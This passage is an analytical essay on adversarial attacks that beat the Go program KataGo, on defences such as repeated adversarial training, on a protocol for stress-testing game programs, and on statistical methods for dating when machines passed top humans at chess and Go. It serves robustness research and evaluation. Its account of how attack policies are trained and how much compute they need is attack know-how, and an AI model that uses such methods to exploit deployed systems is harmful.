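Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's training had covered too few kinds of attack. They took the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues had first attacked and trained it with 18% of its games against the latest adversary. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved program and repeated the process for nine rounds.

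The program learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the final adversary, which trained after the last round of defence, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as the program's.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries without access to the versions from the earlier rounds, to test how an outsider would do. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. This was the best result of any defence, and it suggests that nine rounds had made a strong attack harder to find.

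The defence made KataGo about 115 Elo points weaker in ordinary play. The original program won 66% of its games against the defended version when each side used 4,096 visits. The defended version was also still vulnerable to attack.

### A transformer network

If Wu's explanation is right, the type of network may matter. KataGo used a convolutional network, which passes information across the board a few points at a time, as in Wu's description of walking along a group. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play.

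The researchers estimate that their transformer-based Go program reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. Its two wins in three games against professionals are no better evidence than Shin's 2–1 win, but the estimate also draws on comparisons with KataGo and games on KGS. After further training, the cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

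This shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. It tells us less about how well a fully trained transformer would do, because this one had received less than 3% as much training as the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but still got some wrong.

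| Program attacked | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
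| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | First fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Second fresh adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high partly because it includes the adversary's earlier training against KataGo. The additional training against the transformer took somewhat less compute than training the transformer itself.

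### KataGo in 2026

In May 2024, Wu's KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks because they would have had to adapt their software first, so their results apply directly only to networks released up to that month.

Results up to then give little reason to assume that the problem has gone. New adversaries won 47%, 65% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits against three successive networks, each trained more on ring positions than the last. The attacks differed in method and in how much compute they used, so the rise does not mean that KataGo was getting worse. But there was no sign of steady progress against new attacks, and a change to transformers would not be enough reason to expect any.

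Shin's match in July 2026 does not help, because he did not try the attack. It would be much better evidence if a new adversary failed against the exact network and settings used in Seoul.

### Was the contest fair to KataGo?

The strongest adversary played about a million training games against opponents that could not learn from them. At four hours a game, a human would need about 460 years of nonstop play to get through that many. No human champion has been tested this way, but a patient attacker who could practice against an unchanging copy of one would probably find a weakness.

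The experiments partly support this objection. Over the nine rounds, training the defender to stop known attacks took 282 processor-days, while training the attacker took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A KataGo that could retrain between games might have lost badly to Pelrine at first and then started to win, as Kasparov did in 1996.

But Pelrine could learn the attack from the adversary's games, so he did not need a million games of his own or any access to the bot's network. The search that found the attack took a lot of computation, but it had to succeed only once. Anybody can now use the attack, including against programs such as FineArt, whose code is secret.

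The kind of mistake a program makes also matters. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. Roughly, a program fails it if an ordinary player could take over at certain moments and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. KataGo clearly fails, because an amateur can almost always stop the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. A novice can learn this defense from one sentence of advice, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the large cyclic attack after training on ring positions for 17 months.

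So the objection is a valid criticism of comparing KataGo with a human champion, who would adapt after a loss or two. But it does not make KataGo safer to rely on, because most people use a program that stays the same until they install a new version.

### A protocol for testing a program

The organisers should first settle the network, the number of visits, the hardware and the rules, including how dead stones count. The passing attack shows that a scoring rule can decide nearly every game.

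They should then decide what the attackers can see. A human opponent normally has only past games and perhaps some practice. An attacker with a copy of the program can also run the network on any position, as Wang and colleagues did, or read the numbers inside it. These are different tests, so their results need separate rows in the report. With full access, an attacker can score 50% by copying the program, without finding any weakness, so a score near 50% does not prove an exploit. The attacker should also play ordinary opponents, because if it beats them too, it may just be a better Go player.

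For human testers, I would separate finding an exploit from using one.

One group could get a fixed number of practice games, say fifty, and no hints, while a second group studies records of a known attack. If only the second group wins, the weakness is hard to discover but easy to pass on, as with the attack Pelrine used. The scored games must be new, because an attacker who plays hundreds of games and reports the best run of fifteen will overstate how often he wins.

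The main question in testing with machine attackers is how much computation to allow them. The result can depend heavily on this amount, as shown by the cyclic adversary's progress against the version of KataGo that could not pass early.

| Training so far, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| 1% | Close to 0% |
| 4.7% | 65% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14% | 96% |

A tester who stopped at 1% of KataGo's training compute would have reported that it was safe with 4,096 visits. The attack also improved little for a few hundred processor-days and then improved suddenly. Testers should therefore budget at least 15% of the compute used to train the program and record results at several points along the way. They should also report the least compute an attack needed to win more than half its games.

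The scored games should cover several levels of search, including the level people use in practice. Tseng and colleagues offer a useful comparison of how quickly a program's results improve with more search against a fixed version of itself and against the adversary. If the program needs much more search to overcome the adversary, extra thinking time is a poor defence.

### What a failed search proves

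The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the corrected KataGo, so the exact method puts its chance of winning a game below 0.4%. The bound was correct for that adversary, but the next adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the same program at 4,096 visits. Playing more games makes the estimate for one attack more precise but gives no information about attacks that nobody has found.

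A better guide is how often a search misses an exploit that exists. Tseng and colleagues list six adversaries that trained against opponents with at most 512 visits. Three of the six still worked at high visits. Each of the three programs attacked lost to at least one of these successful adversaries at high visits, so the other three searches had missed a weakness.

Suppose a search finds an existing exploit half the time, and we are initially 80% sure that a program has one. One failed search lowers this to 67%, and three independent failures lower it to 33%. Real searches are less independent because they tend to use the same training method and start from the same earlier adversaries. Three failures by teams with different methods would be stronger evidence than ten by one team, but they would still only support a claim about attacks that use a stated amount of compute against a stated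 version of the program.

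## Turning a strength estimate into a crossing date

Most people who cite these matches want a crossing date, the date when machines passed the best human at a game. For chess, published dates include 1997 and 2006. For Go, the usual dates are 2016 and 2017, but after the attacks on KataGo some people argued that machines had not passed humans at all. Those who disagree accept the same game results but apply different criteria.

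### Five criteria

The easiest criterion for a program to meet is winning one game against a top player, and the next is winning a whole match. The third, probable parity, is met when the results give at least a 50% chance that the program is the stronger player. The fourth, near-certain superiority, requires the whole 95% interval for the program's lead over the best human to be above zero. The fifth and strictest also requires that there be no known exploit a human could use to beat the program.

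| Criterion | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First game won | February 1996 | March 2016 |
| First match won | May 1997 | March 2016 |
| Probable parity | May 1997 for Deep Blue, about 2003 for commercial programs | March 2016 |
| Near-certain superiority | About 2006 | January 2017 |
| No known human exploit | Late 2005 at the earliest | Not reached by May 2024, untested since |

Under the first four criteria, the crossing dates for chess span ten years and those for Go span ten months, mainly because Go programs were improving much faster when they passed the best players.

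Each date also depends on the time limit and the human opponent. Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994, two years before Deep Blue beat him in a slow game. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3. But four of those games were blitz, and Anand won the two played at tournament speed by 1.5–0.5.

Machines matched weaker humans earlier. Equal numbers of humans and programs played each other every year in the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, and in 1994 they tied 114–114. The humans ranged from masters to grandmasters, so the tie indicates when machines reached the level of a good tournament player, while the champion was still well ahead.

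### The chess matches of 2002 to 2006

Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* records that Kasparov's defeat on 11 May 1997 was the first time a world champion lost a match to a computer. But the next two such contests ended in ties. The later computer opponents were mostly commercial programs running on machines anyone could buy, apart from Hydra, a custom machine with 64 processors.

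| Date | Match | Program's score | Elo relative to the opponent | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 0 | −194 to +194 |
| Early 2003 | Deep Junior against Kasparov | 3–3 | 0 | −229 to +229 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz against Kasparov | 2–2 | 0 | −292 to +292 |
| 2005 | Hydra against Michael Adams | 5.5–0.5 | +417 | +82 to +1,070 |
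| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 4–2 | +120 | −108 to +383 |

Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, had much better conditions in 2002 than Kasparov had in New York. The Fritz team froze the program's code before the match and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. He won two games with anti-computer play and led 3–1 at halfway. The team could apparently still change the program's openings, since ChessBase credits its opening work with keeping the queens on the board in the next two games, both of which Kramnik lost. He resigned the second in a position he could have defended. Scoring that game as a draw would have given him the match 4.5–3.5.

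Together, the three tied matches add up to 9–9 over 18 games, with four wins for each side, and the exact interval narrows to 124 points either way. This treats three different programs as one player and Kramnik and Kasparov as another, which is tolerable for dating commercial programs in general. With a uniform prior, the probability that the programs were stronger is exactly 50%, so they only just meet the criterion of probable parity.

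Hydra's win over Adams is the only match in the table whose interval excludes zero, but Adams was ranked seventh in the world. His rating in 2000 had been 2755, 96 points below Kasparov's record of 2851. If the best human of 2005 was ahead of Adams by about the same margin, the lower end of Hydra's interval would be −14 relative to that player.

Two team matches in Bilbao have the same drawback. Programs beat groups of grandmasters there by 8.5–3.5 in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005. Including the Hydra match and Kramnik's second match, the machines scored 26 points out of 36, which corresponds to a rating lead of 166 points, with an interval from +74 to +265. But the three humans in the 2004 match had an average rating of 2681, 170 below Kasparov's record.

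Kramnik lost the 2006 match in Bonn without winning a game, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reported. He had again practised with a copy of the program. In game two, he overlooked a threat of mate in one when the position was even. A draw would have made the match score 3.5–2.5, the same as in Deep Blue's win, although he might then have played the last game less aggressively.

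By then, specialists no longer treated the result as an upset. In *Fritz Wins Match 4:2*, Shahade (2006) wrote that machines tended to be big favourites under the conditions of the time, though she thought longer games or longer matches might even the chances somewhat.

The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao. A year later, Kramnik aimed for anti-computer positions in his first five games and got four draws and a loss. That is some evidence that the old methods had stopped working, so late 2005 is the earliest reasonable date for the last criterion. But a few dozen games of ordinary play are a poor test for exploits, since the search that found KataGo's weakness took about a million games.

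### Go between 2016 and 2017

In Go, AlphaGo met the first three criteria within a week in Seoul. If any professional counts as a top player, the first game win and first match win came in October 2015, when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

The conclusion that the machine was probably at parity in March 2016 depends on the prior, but not heavily. Even the sceptic, whose prior was equivalent to having seen the machine lose 4–1, ended at 50%.

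AlphaGo's 60 online wins in December 2016 and January 2017 met the fourth criterion. Their lower bound of +479 is measured against the average opponent, who was weaker than Ke Jie, but it is high enough to meet the criterion even if Ke Jie was much stronger. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in May 2017 could not have met the criterion alone, because its lower bound is −154.

The evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than the best human became strong enough in January 2017, but AlphaGo had presumably passed the best human some months before. The chess dates also mark when the evidence became strong enough, not when the program passed the best human. People who ask when machines passed humans usually want the earlier date, which we have to estimate from the program's lead and its rate of improvement.

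### The dates AI Impacts chose

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. That was above the highest human rating up to then, Kasparov's 2851, and above Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2882. The page rejects 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning the match did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

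However, another AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates superhuman chess programs to the 1997 match. The dates differ by nine years only because one page uses a match win and the other uses a rating.

The Swedish list has a great advantage over exhibition matches because the association rates programs from thousands of games at tournament time limits. But nearly all of those games are between programs, and the association calibrated the list against humans in 2000. An error of 100 points in that calibration would move the crossing date by about two years. Hardware matters about as much. When the association moved some programs to a faster computer in 2008, the average program on the list gained 120 points.

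*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post that plots the same list, shows the program Shredder 9 surpassing human level by 2005. The one-year difference is well within these errors.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) chose 2017 as the crossing date. She accepts that beating Ke Jie in May did not prove AlphaGo was better overall, but she also points to the next version, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the next version should win more than half.

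The argument works because 89 wins in 100 correspond to a lead of 363 Elo points, and a player 363 points behind Ke Jie would score 11% against him. By the exact method, the May version's three wins put its expected score at 29% or higher, well above the 11% that Grace's argument requires. A 29% score corresponds to a rating 154 points below Ke Jie's, so adding the 363-point lead puts the October version at least 209 points ahead of him. Allowing for luck in the 100 games would lower that bound to about 100 points.

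The argument also assumes that ratings are transitive, so if one program beat Ke Jie and a second program beats the first, the second would beat Ke Jie too. By the same reasoning, the adversarial program that beats KataGo would be far stronger than any human, but a novice has beaten it. The assumption is much safer in Grace's case because the October version learned by playing itself and was never trained specifically to beat the May version.

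AI Impacts used the dates to measure how long machines took to cross the human range. Its figures are about 49 years for chess, from 1957 to 2006, and more than 30 for Go, from before 1987 to 2017. It based the end of the chess period on a rating, but the end of the Go period on a match and an inference from it. If it had also used the match against the top player for chess, the chess period would have been 40 years.

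### Converting rating error to time

If a program leads by D points on the day of a match and has been improving by r points a year, it reached parity D/r years earlier:

crossing date = match date − D / r

Dividing both ends of the rating interval by r in the same way gives a range of dates.

The Swedish list gives a value of r for chess. Its top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or 58 points a year, and then to 3558 by July 2020, or 47 a year. AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Fifty points a year is therefore a reasonable round figure for the 1990s, though it reflects improvements in both commercial programs and the computers they ran on.

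DeepMind's chart shows that AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee matches, or about 120 a month.

| | Deep Blue, May 1997 | AlphaGo, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lead | +58 | +241 |
| 95% interval | −140 to +313 | −161 to +918 |
| Assumed rate of improvement | 50 points a year | 120 points a month |
| Estimated date of parity | Early 1996 | January 2016 |
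| Range of dates | Early 1991 to early 2000 | July 2015 to April 2016 |

AlphaGo's rating interval is more than twice as wide as Deep Blue's, but its range of possible crossing dates spans only nine months, compared with nine years for Deep Blue. A fast-improving program spends little time near human level, so even a very rough estimate of its strength gives a fairly precise crossing date. Chess programs took years to gain a few hundred points, so no six-game match could have fixed the date to within a year or two.

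Results from other games can narrow both ranges. The early end of the chess range would make IBM's machine Kasparov's equal already in 1991, but Deep Thought scored 2.5 out of 7 at Hannover that year. The early end for Go would put AlphaGo more than 300 points above Lee in October 2015, which is hard to believe because it lost two informal games to Fan Hui that month. The late end for chess is hypothetical, because IBM had retired Deep Blue by 2000. It means that a machine 140 points behind Kasparov in 1997 would have caught up in early 2000 if it had improved at the usual rate.

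The assumed rate of improvement is also uncertain, and may be badly wrong for Deep Blue. Its estimated rating rose from 120 points below Kasparov's to 58 above in the 15 months between their two matches, or about 140 points a year relative to him. At that rate, the nine-year range would shrink to little more than three years. But each estimate has an error of more than 200 points, so the two matches alone are weak evidence that the machine improved.

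Humans also improve, so strictly r should be the rate at which the program gains on them. In chess, this makes almost no difference, because the record human rating rose only about two points a year, from Kasparov's 2851 in 1999 to Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts suspects that some of that gain came from players learning from programs.

The same calculation works for the commercial programs. They tied Kramnik and Kasparov overall across 18 games, whose average date is early 2003. At an improvement of 50 points a year, an error of 124 points is about two and a half years either way, so the range for the crossing date runs from mid-2000 to mid-2005.

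Deep Junior's result at Dortmund in July 2000 is an independent check on that range. The program scored 4.5 out of 9 against grandmasters, a performance rating of about 2703, which is 148 points below Kasparov's record. A program gaining 50 points a year would close that gap in three years, around mid-2003. With only nine games, this estimate has an error of about three and a half years, so its close agreement with the range is partly luck.

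This is also the main reason for dating near-certain superiority in chess to about 2006. No match establishes such superiority over the best human, but the range of dates for parity ends in mid-2005 and the programs kept improving.

### The bias in dating by the first match win

A program that keeps challenging the champion while it improves gets several chances to win a match by luck before it is actually as strong, so the date of its first match win, though the easiest to look up, can be too early.

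Suppose a program starts 300 points below parity and plays a five-game match, without draws, each time it has gained another 100 points. Its chance of winning the match is 2.7% at −300, 9.4% at −200 and 25% at −100. The chance that it loses all three is

0.973 × 0.906 × 0.749 = 0.66

so it wins a match before reaching parity about one time in three. More frequent matches make this more likely.

| Matches played | Chance that the first win comes before parity | Program's lead at its median first win |
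|---|---|---|
| Every 100 Elo | 34% | 0 |
| Every 50 Elo | 67% | −50 |
| Every 25 Elo | 92% | −125 |

For a program that gains 50 Elo a year, the last row corresponds to playing the champion twice a year, and the median first win would come two and a half years too early. Longer matches would reduce the bias because the weaker player would win fewer of them.

The estimated date can also be too late, because champions rarely play programs and a program can be ahead for years before anyone finds out. Kramnik played no match against a program between 2002 and 2006, so a date based on the first commercial program to beat the champion could be up to four years late.

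Developers may also wait to play a match until they expect to win. To have a 90% chance of winning a five-game match without draws, a program needs a lead of about 194 points. At 50 points a year, a chess program would take almost four years after parity to build that lead, while AlphaGo gained as many points in under two months.

It is hard to say which bias was larger for Deep Blue. IBM's machines played Kasparov in 1989, 1996 and 1997. The last two matches were only about 60 points apart on the Swedish trend, which favours an early first win, but the gap of more than six years before the second attempt favours a late one. AlphaGo beat a top player at its first attempt, after gaining 600 points since its previous public opponent, so any bias probably makes the date a month or two late.

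The better method uses every match, including those the program lost, to estimate when it became stronger than the top humans, and treats the first win as one result among several.

### Whether a program with a known exploit is superhuman

A rate of improvement doesn't help predict when a program will meet the last criterion, because a better attack can appear at any time. The results against KataGo started an argument about whether the word "superhuman" still applied to Go programs.

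*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, argued that Go programs were probably not superhuman because human players could reliably beat the strongest ones. One of these players was Kellin Pelrine, whom the post's author took to be a 6-dan amateur and compared to an international master in chess. An earlier title called Go "unsolved", but the author changed it after readers pointed out that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go.

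One reader found the framing misleading because a program had discovered the strategy, after a search that used a substantial fraction of the compute needed to train KataGo. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation. He argued that if he studied Carlsen's games with a computer, found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings and won with it, everyone would say he had beaten Carlsen.

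The reader answered that the adversary had the equivalent of a Carlsen simulator it could consult millions of times, which is far more than a collection of past games, and that a win obtained that way would be a borderline case. Another reader expected Carlsen to already have an answer to the refutation. These are good objections to comparing Pelrine's wins with a normal match. They matter less to whether a person can beat KataGo today, because Pelrine needed the simulator only indirectly and the next player does not need it.

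Several readers also suspected that only KataGo had the flaw, since the adversary won just 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A member of the research team replied that this was still far more than a player as weak as the adversary should win. He said that someone who scored 3.5% against the world number one would be rated about 3250, among the top 250 in the world, yet he had beaten the adversary himself as a weak amateur. The first reader withdrew the objection. Later that year, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) added FineArt to the list of programs with a similar flaw.

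The people closest to the work use narrower terms than "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Adam Gleave, the research team's leader, says his team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's developer, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Wu's two phrases correspond to different dates, because the flaw has almost no effect on average results. Wu estimates that large, dangerous rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If a program 500 points above the best human lost every one of those games, its expected score would fall by less than 0.001. That is equivalent to about three Elo points, or one day of AlphaGo's progress in early 2016, so discovering the exploit is no reason to change the date on which programs became superhuman on average.

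For the worst case, we first have to decide which opponents count. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* defines a program's exploitability as how much more the best possible opponent would score against it than perfect players would score against each other. In a fair game without draws, perfect players average half a point each over both colours, so exploitability cannot exceed 0.5. Wang and colleagues found an adversary that averaged 0.973 points a game against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473.

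A perfect player would probably beat Shin Jin-seo almost every time too. If any opponent is allowed, KataGo and the best human would both be close to maximally exploitable, so comparing their exploitability does not tell us which is stronger. The criterion is only useful if it is limited to exploits that a human can carry out.

Even then, a fair comparison would use the same standard for machines and human champions, which people rarely do. Nobody calls Shin weaker than an amateur just because some undiscovered trick might beat him.

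| What we compare | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary results of both | Programs ahead since 2016 or early 2017 |
| Both after a long search for weaknesses, with no chance to adapt | Unknown, because nobody has searched for the human's |
| Both after such a search, with time to adapt | Unknown, though the human would probably recover faster |
| Program after a search, human in ordinary play | Human ahead if he knows the exploit |

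The LessWrong post relies on the last row, which compares a program at its worst with humans at their normal strength. That standard is sensible for someone who has to depend on the program, since real opponents may know the exploit, but it is a poor basis for saying that humans are still better at Go. Lee Sedol overstated the programs' strength when he called them an "entity that cannot be defeated", but a professional who plays KataGo normally will still lose nearly every game.

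A worst-case date can also turn out to be wrong years later. In 2018, a careful writer could have said that programs had met all five criteria in Go, because nobody knew of an exploit that humans could use against the best ones. The ring problem was probably already there, since Wu found it in three other programs that had learned the same way. A claim that no exploit is known should therefore include its date and how much searching had been done.

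### A template for reporting a crossing date

A useful report states the criterion and a range of crossing dates, with enough detail for a reader to recalculate the range using a different rate of improvement. The two examples below use parity as the criterion.

| Item | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Mostly standard tournament play | Two hours each, plus overtime |
| Program | Leading commercial programs on computers of the time | AlphaGo, distributed version |
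| Human | Kramnik and Kasparov | Lee Sedol |
| Criterion | Parity, an expected score of one half | Parity, an expected score of one half |
| Games | 18, score 9–9, 2002–2003 | 5, score 4–1, March 2016 |
| Assumed rate of improvement | 50 Elo a year | 120 Elo a month |
| Best estimate | Early 2003 | January 2016 |
| 95% range from the games alone | Mid-2000 to mid-2005 | July 2015 to April 2016 |
| Main doubts | Pools three programs; human resigned a defensible position | Rate comes from games between programs; Lee had not seen this version |
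| Exploits | Anti-computer play won games in 2002 and 2003 but not in Kramnik's 2006 match | Outsiders could not test AlphaGo; similar programs lost to the cyclic attack from 2022 |

The ranges allow only for luck in the games, so a writer who doubts the assumed rate of improvement can redo the calculation with a different one. At 25 Elo a year, for example, the chess range would run from early 1998 to early 2008. A one-sentence summary could be that commercial chess programs drew level with the top two players between 2000 and 2005, assuming they gained about 50 Elo a year.
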